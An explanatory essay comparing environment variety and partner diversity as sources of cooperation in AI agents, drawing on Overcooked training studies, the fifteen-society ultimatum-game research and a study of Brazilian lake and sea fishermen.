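# Whether cooperative dispositions in AI agents come from the structure of their environments or from exposure to partners

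## The question and the concepts it needs

Research on cooperative AI studies how to build artificial agents that work well with one another and with people. One open question is whether an agent's cooperative behaviour comes from the environments in which it learns or the partners with whom it learns. Social scientists ask a similar question about people. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues linked fairness in fifteen small-scale societies to the way each society makes its living. It is unclear whether that finding is a reason to vary the tasks an AI agent faces.

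Suppose a designer wants an agent that can play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with people it has never met, and she has a fixed number of practice steps to train it. She can generate many kitchens and let the agent practise in all of them with a copy of itself, or she can keep one kitchen and train many partners for the agent. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, giving every method 3 billion steps.

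Equal steps for the final agents don't quite mean equal total training, though, because a designer has to train the partners first, and a pool trained in one kitchen may be of little use in the next. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied kitchens and partners together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They used 3 billion steps per agent and drew their pool from six partner agents. If each partner also took 3 billion steps, the finished agent required about 21 billion in total, although a designer could reuse the pool for other agents.

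### Three games about sharing

To study willingness to share, economists use games in which strangers divide real money, usually anonymously and only once. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, holds a sum and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept anything above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. But in the earlier experiments that Henrich and colleagues summarise, university students most often offer half, their mean offer is between 40 and 45 percent, and they reject offers of 20 percent about half the time.

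Those rejections make the offers harder to interpret. A proposer who offers 20 of 100 units and faces an even chance of rejection keeps 40 on average, while one who offers 50 and is sure to be accepted keeps 50. So a selfish proposer will look generous among people who reject low offers. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the offer, so a selfish proposer gives nothing. Among students, the most common gift is zero, but the mean is usually 20 to 30 percent. The drop in giving from the ultimatum game to the dictator game is a rough measure of how much of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection.

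The public goods game sets each player's interest against the group's. Each of $n$ players starts with an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor $r$ and divides it equally, whoever paid in, so player $i$ ends with

$$e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

With four players, 10 units each and a factor of 1.5, each unit a player contributes returns only 0.375 to that player. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Four selfish players keep 10 units each, while four players who contribute everything end with 15 each. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 21.25. Students who play once contribute between 40 and 60 percent of their units on average, though most give either everything or nothing. When they play repeatedly with the same partners, contributions fall towards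 zero.

### Learning with a partner

Most of the AI agents in this debate learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy so that actions that brought higher rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When several agents learn at once, each one's surroundings include the others' behaviour. In a common-payoff game, all the agents receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, such as the public goods game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

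Jha and colleagues built a small common-payoff game that shows the main difficulty. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of an open grid. Two green squares lie equally far from both agents, one above them and one below. Every step subtracts a point, and both agents earn 3 points for each step on which they occupy different green squares. Two plans are equally good: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse.

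The easiest way to train for this is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Early on, red may happen to go up slightly more often. Blue then does better by going down, which makes going up even better for red, and the pair soon settles into a fixed habit. Such a habit is a convention, which works only if the partner follows it too, like driving on the left. Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games because a copy that exploits an agent's weaknesses keeps giving it new problems to solve. In a common-payoff game, the new problems stop once the pair has a plan that works, because neither agent gains by trying something else alone.

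The problem appears when agents meet unfamiliar partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which typically differ only in the random seed, the number that initializes the computer's random choices. If each run is equally likely to settle on either plan, half of these pairs will head for the same square, even though every agent scores perfectly with its own copy. Researchers use cross-play to estimate zero-shot coordination, meaning how well an agent works with a new partner at the first meeting. This estimate can be too high, because if every run happens to reach the same convention, agents score well without adapting to their partners. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different learning algorithms.

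Population-based training addresses the problem by varying the partners. The designer first trains a pool of agents from different seeds, and may add snapshots from earlier in their training so the pool includes less skilled players. A new agent then trains with partners from this pool. Because some partners go up and others go down, the new agent does best by watching its partner and taking the other square.

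Procedural generation varies the grid instead. A program places the green squares and the agents anew in every episode, and one agent practises with a copy of itself on all these layouts. The rule "red goes up" doesn't help when both squares lie to the left, so the agent has to attend to the layout. It may also learn to attend to what its partner is doing, but this isn't guaranteed, because the rule "red takes the more northerly square" works on nearly every grid and is just as arbitrary as "red goes up".

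### The three objectives side by side

All three training methods rest on one quantity, the average score that two agents earn together in one environment:

$$S(\pi,\rho;m)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+r_1+\dots+r_H\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of the agent in training, which Zhang and colleagues call the cooperator, $\rho$ is its partner's policy, and $m$ is the environment. At each time step $t$, both agents act and receive the same reward $r_t$, which depends on the state of the game and the combination of their actions. $H$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random, including the starting position and the agents' own random choices. Plain self-play maximises $S(\pi,\pi;m_0)$, with the agent in both roles and a single environment $m_0$. The three objectives extend this in different ways, and the subscript under each $\mathbb{E}$ shows what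 the designer draws at random and averages over.

| What varies | What the agent maximises | In the two-square game |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | $J_{\text{partners}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}}\,S(\pi,\rho;m_0)$ | One grid; partners with different habits |
| Environments | $J_{\text{env}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\,S(\pi,\pi;m)$ | Many grids; its own copy |
| Both | $J_{\text{both}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\in\mathcal{M},\,\rho\in\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}}\,S(\pi,\rho;m)$ | Many grids; partners with different habits |

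$\mathcal{P}$ is the pool of partners, $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of environments, and $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is a pool of partners trained across those environments. Each $J$ is the average that training is meant to increase.

In $J_{\text{env}}$ the same policy $\pi$ controls both the agent and its partner. Changing the agent's policy also changes its partner's, so the agent never meets a partner that follows a different rule. On every grid the "northerly square" rule sends the two copies straight to different squares and scores close to the maximum. An adaptive policy, which waits to see where the partner is heading and then takes the other square, loses a step or two when both copies wait. $J_{\text{env}}$ therefore scores the arbitrary rule slightly higher. If an agent does learn to adapt under this objective, it must be because the learning process finds adaptive policies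 more easily than clever conventions, and only experiments can settle whether it does. $J_{\text{partners}}$ and $J_{\text{both}}$ penalise the arbitrary rule directly, provided the pool contains partners that break it.

The collection $\mathcal{M}$ is also narrower than the phrase "many environments" suggests. For both Jha's group and Zhang's, every environment is a kitchen where the agent makes soup. The actions, rules and reward are the same in each, and only the starting state differs.

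Lastly, both players receive the same reward, $r_t$. None of the three objectives has a term that trades the agent's own gain against its partner's, so the agent never has to give up reward for anyone else. Any willingness to sacrifice that it develops would be a by-product of training.

### Skill and disposition

Cooperative skill is the ability to coordinate well when everyone wants the same outcome, which is all the two-square game requires. Cooperative disposition is a stable readiness to give up some of one's own gain for others or for the group, as when an agent contributes to a public good it could have enjoyed without contributing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to reach it, from conflict, where selfish incentives leave everyone worse off than they need be.

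A demonstration in the same report shows that agents who all mean well can still lack the skill to cooperate, a problem that more goodwill would not fix. One copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, was fine-tuned on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

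Greater general ability does not guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same language model in a setting where each copy could help the others without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong link in either direction. The difference between o3-mini and o3 is more telling, because the more capable model did worse even though helping required no sacrifice.

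Disposition is harder to observe, because a generous act can have a selfish motive. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means and conditions to do so. They placed recent language models in a simulated economy where models need credits to pay for their own upkeep, and let each one choose how to divide credits and pleasant tasks between itself and another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to most counterparts once it learned that future partners would see its record, which looks at least partly like an effort to build a reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave freely to nearly everyone, and making its record public made little difference. An observer who saw only the public condition could easily have thought the two models were the same kind of cooperator. Perrault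 and Wilder add that changing how the task is framed can dramatically alter these models' behaviour, so current models satisfy the "stable" part of the definition least clearly.

### Structure and variety

Environment structure is what a setting rewards, especially how much agents gain by working with others. Environment variety is how many different tasks or layouts an agent trains on. The two are easy to confuse because changing either one counts as "changing the environment".

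HarvestPatch, one of the games in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the difference between an environment's structure and its variety. Six players collect apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Each player does best in the short run by stripping a patch, but the group does best if everyone holds back. This dilemma comes from the regrowth rule, which is part of the game's structure. McKee and colleagues changed the variety by training agents on anything from one to 10,000 generated layouts of the orchard, all with the same dilemma. A designer could instead keep a single layout and let apples regrow regardless of how many were left nearby, which would remove the dilemma without changing the variety.

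People who hunt in groups for a living are strongly rewarded for cooperation every day, and may never live any other way. Their environment has a pronounced structure but hardly any variety. If they turned out to share more than other people, a designer could learn something about what to reward, but the finding would not be a reason to generate 10,000 layouts.

### Four positions

The argument for environments is that an agent that must cooperate across thousands of layouts cannot rely on memorised moves, so it learns general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way, that also work with unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues take this view and offer their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, as a replacement for training with varied partners.

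Defenders of partner variety reply that strangers are hard to cooperate with because they do things differently. They argue that an agent learns to notice and accommodate those differences by encountering them, and that it will never encounter them in a copy of itself.

A third group argues for varying both partners and kitchen layouts, because real users bring new habits and new kitchens at the same time. Zhang and colleagues average over partners and layouts together. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) chooses partner and layout jointly and gives the agent more practice on the combinations where it scores worst, since a partner who is easy to work with in one kitchen may be very hard to work with in another.

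The remaining possibility is that what the agent starts with matters more than either kind of variety. This could be its learning algorithm, its built-in motives or, for a language model, its earlier training. For example, designers can write a dislike of unequal outcomes into an agent's reward. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this among several built-in motives that have improved cooperation in social dilemmas.

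Reinforcement learning provides a clear example of this last position. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies Hanabi, a card game in which players share one score and cannot see their own cards. The learning algorithm gives agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random. With the bonus at 0.01, agents did best in self-play, with their own copies, and very badly in cross-play. At 0.05, their self-play scores fell slightly, and in the two-player game their cross-play scores rose almost to the same level. The improvement came from changing one number in the algorithm, without a pool of partners or a generator of environments. However, this result is about skill, and players in Hanabi have nothing to sacrifice.

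*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models contribute to a common fund that had to reach a target for the group to avoid a possible loss. Their contributions depended on what their partners contributed and hardly at all on how likely the loss was, even where a change in that risk should have moved a self-interested player from contributing nothing to contributing a full share. But the study measured how already trained models react during play, so it doesn't show that their cooperative dispositions came from exposure to partners. An agent can respond to its partners without having acquired its habits from them.

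*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) bears more directly on earlier training. Models from different companies played competitive games in much the same way, but their cooperation rates differed by as much as 48-fold. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5 and 6.3 percent. People cooperate roughly 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. But companies differ in their whole training process, which may well include both varied tasks and varied partners. The comparison therefore shows that something before deployment strongly affects cooperation, but it doesn't identify the cause.

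## Fairness and livelihood in fifteen small-scale societies

The field evidence that a way of life affects people's willingness to share goes back to 1996, when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. In the early 1990s, the game had seemed to come out much the same wherever economists tried it, with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo making similar offers. The Machiguenga's average offer was 26 percent and their most common offer was 15 percent, yet responders rejected only one of 21 offers. When Henrich ran the same procedure with graduate students at UCLA, the average offer was 48 percent and the most common was half.

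The Machiguenga also gave little in a public goods game, where players cannot reject offers. Each player decided how much to take from a common fund, and whatever remained grew and was split equally among everyone. The Machiguenga left 22 percent on average, while University of Michigan students left 43 percent in the same game. About a quarter of the students left everything in the fund, but none of the Machiguenga did.

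This fits how the Machiguenga live. Families support themselves almost entirely and seldom work with anyone outside the household. Henrich and colleagues report that the Machiguenga did not use personal names until recently, presumably because they had little reason to talk about people who weren't relatives. But a result from a single site could be a fluke, or could come from something odd in how one researcher explained the game. In 1997, twelve experienced field researchers met with several behavioural economists to redesign the games for remote places where many players cannot read. The field researchers then took the games to the communities they knew.

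The resulting study covered three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn farmers, four of nomadic herders and two of settled small-scale farmers. In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game. Each pair played once, neither player knew who the other was, and the sum was worth at least a day's local wages. The researchers also ran six public goods games and three dictator games.

Average offers ranged from about 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is usually between 40 and 50 percent. Responders also varied widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, though nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of offers of 20 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers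 of more than half.

### Games that resemble daily life

In several places, players seemed to treat the game like something they already did. Lamalera's whalers hunt in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more. A designated person cuts each whale they bring back into fixed portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and other community members. In the ultimatum game, 63 percent of Lamalera's proposers offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. Because the sum was worth ten days' wages, dividing it may have felt like sharing out a whale.

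The Aché of Paraguay share meat even more freely. A successful hunter often leaves his catch outside the camp for others to find, and gives up his own share while the other households divide the meat equally. A family's share doesn't depend on how much its hunter brings in. In the game, 79 percent of Aché proposers offered 40 percent or half, another 16 percent offered more than half, and nobody rejected an offer.

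The researcher who ran the Aché games explained the rules by comparing them to the way the Aché divide the fat of a hunted animal, so some of the resemblance between the game and meat-sharing came from the instructions. In a commentary published with the study, the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith adds that Aché who shared more food in real life did not make more generous offers in the game.

The Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, called the public goods game "the harambee game", after the collections that Orma villages hold to build a school or a road. They contributed 58 percent of their money on average, and a quarter of the players gave everything. The Orma expect richer households to give more in a real harambee, and richer players also gave more in the game. But wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee.

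That difference matters for the question of disposition because people who are generous in general should be generous in most games, while people who know the proper way to behave at a harambee will apply that rule only when a game looks like one. Henrich and colleagues think both happen, to degrees that vary by society. The Orma result looks more like a rule for a particular occasion than a general readiness to give.

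The Hadza and the Aché both hunt and share meat widely, but Hadza offers averaged 33 percent, against 48 percent for the Aché. Livelihood alone therefore doesn't determine how much people offer. Perhaps the offers differ because the Hadza enforce sharing by punishment and the Aché don't need to. Many Hadza share reluctantly, because they fear gossip and exclusion, and hunters sometimes wait at the edge of camp until dark so that they can sneak meat home.

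Each of these parallels is persuasive on its own, but they were all drawn after the results were known. A good ethnographer can probably find a custom that fits almost any result. For example, large offers and frequent refusals among the Au and Gnau fit a culture where accepting a big gift puts the receiver in debt. If the Au and Gnau had made small offers instead, a fear of debt might have explained those too. A stricter test has to apply the same rule to every society.

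### Two rankings and one equation

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two indices. The first, payoffs to cooperation, measures how much economic life depends on working with people outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane rank lowest on it and Lamalera ranks highest. The second, aggregate market integration, averages three other rankings: how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household. The team combined these three because they correlate with one another at between 0.67 and 0.91.

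*In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier report on the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, explains why each index might matter. People who produce things together need ways to divide what they produce, so a society with high payoffs to cooperation should develop habits of sharing. People who often trade get used to general principles for dealing with strangers, and playing an anonymous game means dealing with a stranger.

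To make the rankings, the field researchers first discussed what each index meant. They then stood in a line, and each compared the society they had studied with those of their two neighbours, swapping places until nobody needed to move. The two indices turned out to be almost uncorrelated, at about 0.09. That is convenient, because it lets a regression separate their effects. The fitted equation is

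$$\text{offer}=0.261+0.021\times PC+0.012\times AMI,$$

where $PC$ is payoffs to cooperation, $AMI$ is aggregate market integration, and the offer is a fraction of the sum at stake. For Lamalera, with scores of 7 and 9, the equation gives $0.261+0.147+0.108=0.516$, or about 52 percent. For the Machiguenga, with scores of 1 and 4.5, it gives $0.261+0.021+0.054=0.336$, or about 34 percent.

| Society | Livelihood | PC | AMI | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
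|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Whaling and trade | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Aché | Farming and foraging | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Hadza | Foraging | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Orma | Herding | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Shona | Farming | 1 | 10 | 40% | 44% |
| Machiguenga | Slash-and-burn farming | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Achuar | Slash-and-burn farming | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Quichua | Slash-and-burn farming | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

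The equation gets the broad order right. Going from the lowest to the highest score on payoffs to cooperation adds nearly 13 percentage points to the predicted offer, and the same change in market integration adds about 10. Together, the indices account for 47 percent of the variance between groups' average offers, adjusted for the number of predictors. The earlier report gave 68 percent, using a simpler market index and slightly different data. Some of the equation's predictions are far off. For example, it predicts nearly the same offer for the Achuar and the Quichua, neighbours who intermarry, but their actual offers were 18 points apart.

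Only one of the two indices, payoffs to cooperation, clearly measures the structure of the environment. Market integration could reflect structure or exposure, because a herder who sells cattle at market faces different incentives from a forager but also deals with many more people, more of them strangers. Someone who thinks cooperation comes from exposure to partners could also cite the market result, so the coefficient on payoffs to cooperation matters most for the environment view.

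### How much the regression can bear

That coefficient depends heavily on two societies. Lamalera and the Aché have the highest payoffs to cooperation and made the two highest average offers. They also played under some of the most unusual conditions. Lamalera's players divided packs of cigarettes instead of cash, to avoid the appearance of gambling, and the Aché heard the game compared to dividing fat.

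In a rough refit to the published averages, which reproduces the 47 percent, dropping Lamalera lowers the share of variance explained to about 26 percent. Dropping the Aché as well halves the coefficient on payoffs to cooperation, leaving it only about as large as its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero. This is a harsh test because it removes the societies where payoffs to cooperation are highest. Still, most of the evidence for an effect of these payoffs comes from two societies whose generosity has other possible explanations.

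The anthropologist Richard Sosis raised the broader worry that differences in procedure may have affected the results. In some places researchers gathered everyone to explain the game, and in others they went from house to house. People who have just been sitting and talking together may feel friendlier towards an anonymous partner. When Sosis let students eat pizza together before one session of an experiment, they showed much more trust than students in the other sessions.

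The published tables give Sosis's concern some support. In the nine societies where researchers gathered all the players in one place, offers averaged 42 percent. In the four where they visited players separately, average offers ranged from 33 to 36 percent, all below what the equation predicts. Sosis also suspected that a fee for showing up would make players more generous, but offers differed little, averaging about 40 percent with a fee and 38 percent without.

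Henrich and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. Henrich used both methods among the Machiguenga and found no difference. He also used the same procedure with three populations, and the averages were 26 percent for the Machiguenga, 34 percent for the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent for the UCLA students. Another researcher ran identical games with the Achuar and Quichua. So some of the differences between societies must be real. This reply is weaker as a defence of the regression, because differences in procedure could still explain part of the pattern across all fifteen societies even if they don't explain the gap between any particular two.

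Procedure can change offers substantially. The economist Vernon Smith points out that he and his colleagues lowered American undergraduates' average offer from 44 percent to 28 percent, nearly the Machiguenga level, by making the first player earn the role in a trivia contest and describing the game as a sale. The field team replies that Smith's group was looking for changes that would have a large effect, while the field researchers were trying to avoid them, and that no one would add a trivia contest by accident. That seems right for the most dramatic manipulations, but the comparison with dividing fat was also deliberate, even if it was only meant to help people understand the rules.

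The experimenter may also bias the results. Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer argue that the ultimatum game involves three people, because the researcher supplies the money and sees what everyone does. A player might be generous to impress the researcher, who often knew the community well. But this would most naturally raise offers, and most of the societies that differed from students made lower ones. The UCLA students also knew Henrich personally and still played like other Americans. The team found no link between average offers and how long a researcher had spent in the field.

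The rankings are subjective, as the team acknowledges. For social complexity, they had an outside expert who hadn't seen the results make his own ranking, and it correlated 0.9 with Henrich's. They report no such check for payoffs to cooperation. Henrich and colleagues also tried swapping each pair of neighbouring ranks, and both indices still predicted offers. This test addresses small ranking mistakes, but not the possibility that researchers who remembered generous play in their own field site also remembered its daily life as more cooperative.

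A correlation between livelihood and sharing doesn't show which causes which. Whaling may teach people to share, but it may also be that only people who already share well can keep a whaling crew together. The team says it cannot tell, because it has no case where something outside a society changed its livelihood and nothing else. Later studies of fishermen come closer to an answer by comparing neighbours who have the same culture but work differently.

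### Differences within a society

Differences between societies account for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. The two indices explain about half of those differences, so they explain very roughly 6 percent of the variance in individual offers. A Machiguenga and a Lamalera whaler will probably play differently, but two Lamalera whalers may well differ by just as much.

The team mostly failed to explain individual offers by a person's sex, age, schooling, wealth or exposure to markets. Working for wages did not predict ultimatum offers in six societies, and wage workers clearly offered more only among the Orma. Among the Tsimane, people who spoke Spanish or lived closer to the market town did not make larger offers once the team controlled for other differences.

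This is evidence against the idea that trading teaches fairness directly. If it did, people who trade more should offer more than neighbours who trade less. The correlation between trade and offers across societies may be spurious. Alternatively, markets may change the norms of a whole community, and everyone who grows up there learns those norms, however little they trade.

Henrich and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that people acquire many of their preferences from those around them, and that a society's livelihood influences which preferences are there to acquire. On this account, livelihood affects which norms last over generations, while each child learns those norms mainly from other people. If that is right, the fifteen-society study is good evidence that environments matter in the long run, but poor evidence that an individual becomes cooperative by practising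 cooperative tasks.

### Generosity and the fear of rejection

To separate generosity from the fear of rejection, Henrich and colleagues worked out what a selfish proposer would have offered in each society. If responders accept an offer $x$ with probability $a(x)$, a proposer who wants only money and doesn't mind risk chooses $x$ to maximise

$$(1-x)\,a(x).$$

In every group where the team could estimate the best selfish offer, the average offer was higher, but only about half of these groups had a gap that was unlikely to be due to chance. The Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania came close to maximising their income.

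A dislike of risk could lead proposers to make larger offers, but it would have to be absurdly strong to explain the offers they actually made. If responders always accept 40 percent and accept 10 percent two times out of three, both offers earn the proposer 60 percent of the sum on average, but only the larger offer earns it for certain. In the least extreme case, the Shona of Zimbabwe, players would have to value an even chance of winning 9 dollars at 4 cents. When researchers measured attitudes to risk among the Mapuche and Sangu, they found that both groups liked gambles.

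A better explanation is that proposers don't know which offers people will reject, so they may offer more to reduce the risk of rejection. In six groups, the average offer was above even the most pessimistic of a thousand estimates of the best selfish offer, but often only just above it. Among the Machiguenga, the average offer was 26 percent and the most pessimistic estimate was 25 percent. The team accepts that such caution could explain the high offers. So the ultimatum game alone cannot show that these players were willing to give anything up.

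The dictator games, which remove the threat of rejection, are better evidence. The Orma gave 31 percent on average, the Tsimane 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. These gifts were 60 to 86 percent as large as the same groups' ultimatum offers, and giving nothing was rare or absent, unlike among students. But such gifts may depend on the setting. Vernon Smith cites an experiment where 19 percent of players gave nothing when the experimenter supplied the money. That rose to 79 percent when players had earned the money, and to 97 percent when, in addition, nobody could find out what they did.

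This problem matters less for the regression than for the individual offers. When the team added the best selfish offer as a third predictor, it had little effect, and the coefficients on payoffs to cooperation and market integration stayed large. With only nine groups left, those two coefficients fell just short of the usual standard of significance. Differences in the risk of rejection therefore don't seem to be the main reason that societies play differently.

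It is less clear whether individual players have a stable disposition. Across the six groups that played both games, groups with higher ultimatum offers also contributed more to the public good, with a correlation of 0.79. But Eric Alden Smith notes that among both the Tsimane and the Aché, individuals who offered more in one game did not give more in the other. A society can be generous on average in both games even if its individual members are not, for instance if they share customs that cover both games but apply them differently each time they play.

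The games in the fifteen societies also don't show how people would play with practice, because each was a single round. The economist Ken Binmore argues that people start with whatever social norm a game brings to mind and then adapt to its real incentives. In one experiment he describes, about 90 percent of players had stopped contributing to a public good after ten rounds. He thinks the Orma contributed generously because a real harambee is strictly enforced. If he is right, their generosity would have faded as they learned that the game had no such enforcement, but nobody tested this.

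### The second phase

Ordinary ultimatum games may also miss some differences between societies. Simon Gächter, Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni ran public goods games with students in Switzerland, France, Belarus and Russia, and found similar contributions in all four places. Then they let players pay to punish one another. Contributions rose by 90 percent in Zurich but by only 11 percent in Samara, where players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

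In its second phase, the field team made punishment a main subject and also aimed to measure more accurately which offers people reject. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, studied fifteen populations and added a game where an onlooker could pay to penalise a player who gave too little. In every population, some people would pay to punish unequal offers, but some populations punished far more than others. Those that punished more also tended to give more.

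In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) addressed one of the main weaknesses of the first study by replacing its subjective market ranking with the measured percentage of calories that people bought rather than produced themselves. Populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers, and larger communities punished unfairness more. Members of world religions also made fairer offers, though not on every measure.

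The second phase therefore strengthens the evidence for a link between markets and fairness, although the link is still a correlation. It gives only limited support to the environment view, because market integration is the index that mixes a society's incentives with how many strangers its members meet. Payoffs to cooperation is not among the 2010 study's three main predictors, so the case that cooperative work makes people fairer still depends largely on the first study's ranking, and on a few societies at the top of it.

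## Whether the way people work changes how they cooperate

The fifteen-society study left open whether the way people work changes how they share, or the reverse. To find out, researchers need cases where people did not choose how they work. They cannot assign families to work on boats for a generation, but geography, inheritance and government orders have sometimes come close to such an assignment. Researchers can also randomly assign people to a laboratory setting that rewards cooperation, though only briefly.

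### Fishing in crews and fishing alone

*Ode to the Sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) tests whether teamwork makes people more cooperative by comparing fishermen in north-eastern Brazil who work on a lake with others who work on the sea about 50 kilometres away. The lake fishermen use small boats and light gear that one person can handle. At sea, the waves, currents and heavier fish call for larger boats and nets that take several people to haul, so fishermen go out in crews of two to eight, usually with the same people. Crew members can't easily see who is pulling hard, so each is tempted to let the others do the work.

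The two groups of fishermen are much more alike than whalers and forest farmers are. They earn about the same and have few other jobs available. Gneezy and colleagues met no fisherman who had moved from one setting to the other. Where a man lives largely determines whether he fishes alone or in a crew.

The participants were 219 people from eight lake villages and 102 from three sea villages. They played each game once, with partners they could not identify, and on average earned more than two days' income. Besides the ultimatum game, they played a public goods game in groups of three and decided how much of ten points to give to an orphanage outside their own society. In the trust game, one player could send up to five points to another, the experimenter tripled that amount, and the second player chose how much to return. In the stag hunt, each of two players picked either a safe option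 worth seven points or a risky one worth ten if both picked it and nothing otherwise. A lottery measured participants' willingness to take risks.

| Measure | People | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent in the trust game | 131 | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 122 | 32.6% | 43.5% |
| Ultimatum offer | 122 | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 131 | 13.9% | 12.9% |
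| Donation to the orphanage | 289 | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Contribution to the public good | 272 | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| Chose the risky option in the stag hunt | 289 | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Share staked in the lottery | 289 | 30.3% | 34.8% |

The differences in the lottery and in the lowest acceptable offer could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, though the public goods result is only barely so (p = 0.047).

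The donations are the best evidence about disposition, because the orphanage could not reject a gift or return a favour, and the experimenter turned away while people decided. The ultimatum offers are harder to interpret. Responders in the two places would accept almost the same offers, so sea fishermen did not face a greater risk of rejection. But when Gneezy and colleagues asked proposers for the lowest offer they would accept themselves, those at sea named a higher amount, so they may also have expected responders to demand more.

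The stag hunt is closer to a test of cooperative skill. In this game, sea fishermen tried for the better outcome more often than lake fishermen, which is a narrower finding than Gneezy and colleagues' conclusion that they are better at coordinating. Two randomly paired sea fishermen would make the same choice 50 percent of the time, against about 57 percent for lake fishermen, and they would earn only slightly more on average, about 6.0 points against 5.8. Because only half the sea fishermen chose the risky option, it was worth five points on average, less than the seven guaranteed by the safe option.

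Gneezy and colleagues also averaged trust-game returns, ultimatum offers, donations and contributions into one index of cooperation, which was 43.8 percent at sea and 35.6 percent at the lake. Some of this gap arises because women scored lower and made up about a quarter of the lake participants but almost none of the sea participants. Controlling for sex, age, education and income reduces the gap to 5.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

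Even this may overstate the certainty, because each village's location determined whether its fishermen worked on the lake or the sea, and there were only eleven villages. The three sea villages averaged 40, 45 and 48 percent on the index. The eight lake villages ranged from 25 to 43 percent, and four of them scored slightly above the lowest sea village. A rank test that counts each village as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.13. The procedure also differed a little. Sea fishermen played all the games in one session, starting with the trust and ultimatum games, while lake fishermen played those two in a separate session months after the others.

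### Choosing the work or learning from it

If cooperative people moved to the sea villages, or uncooperative people left them, migration could explain the gap in cooperation even if the work had no effect. About 21 percent of the lake participants and 4 percent of the sea participants had moved to their village after they started fishing, but excluding them barely changes the gap. Within four years, 22 percent of participants in seven lake villages had stopped fishing or moved away, but they had played much like those who stayed. Gneezy and colleagues cannot rule out that more cooperative families settled by the sea generations ago.

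To check whether some other difference between the communities explained the seven-point gap among fishermen, the researchers returned in 2012 and ran the donation game with women who did not fish. The 20 lake women gave 27 percent and the 34 sea women gave 24 percent. If the sea villages' schools, churches or upbringing made everyone there more generous, the sea women should have given more than the lake women. The result suggests that the fishing matters, although a gap that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 54.

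The women's result is also some evidence against the view that people learn cooperation from those around them. The sea women lived in the same villages as the more generous fishermen but apparently did not pick up their habits. Perhaps people learn to cooperate only when they work with cooperative partners and depend on them.

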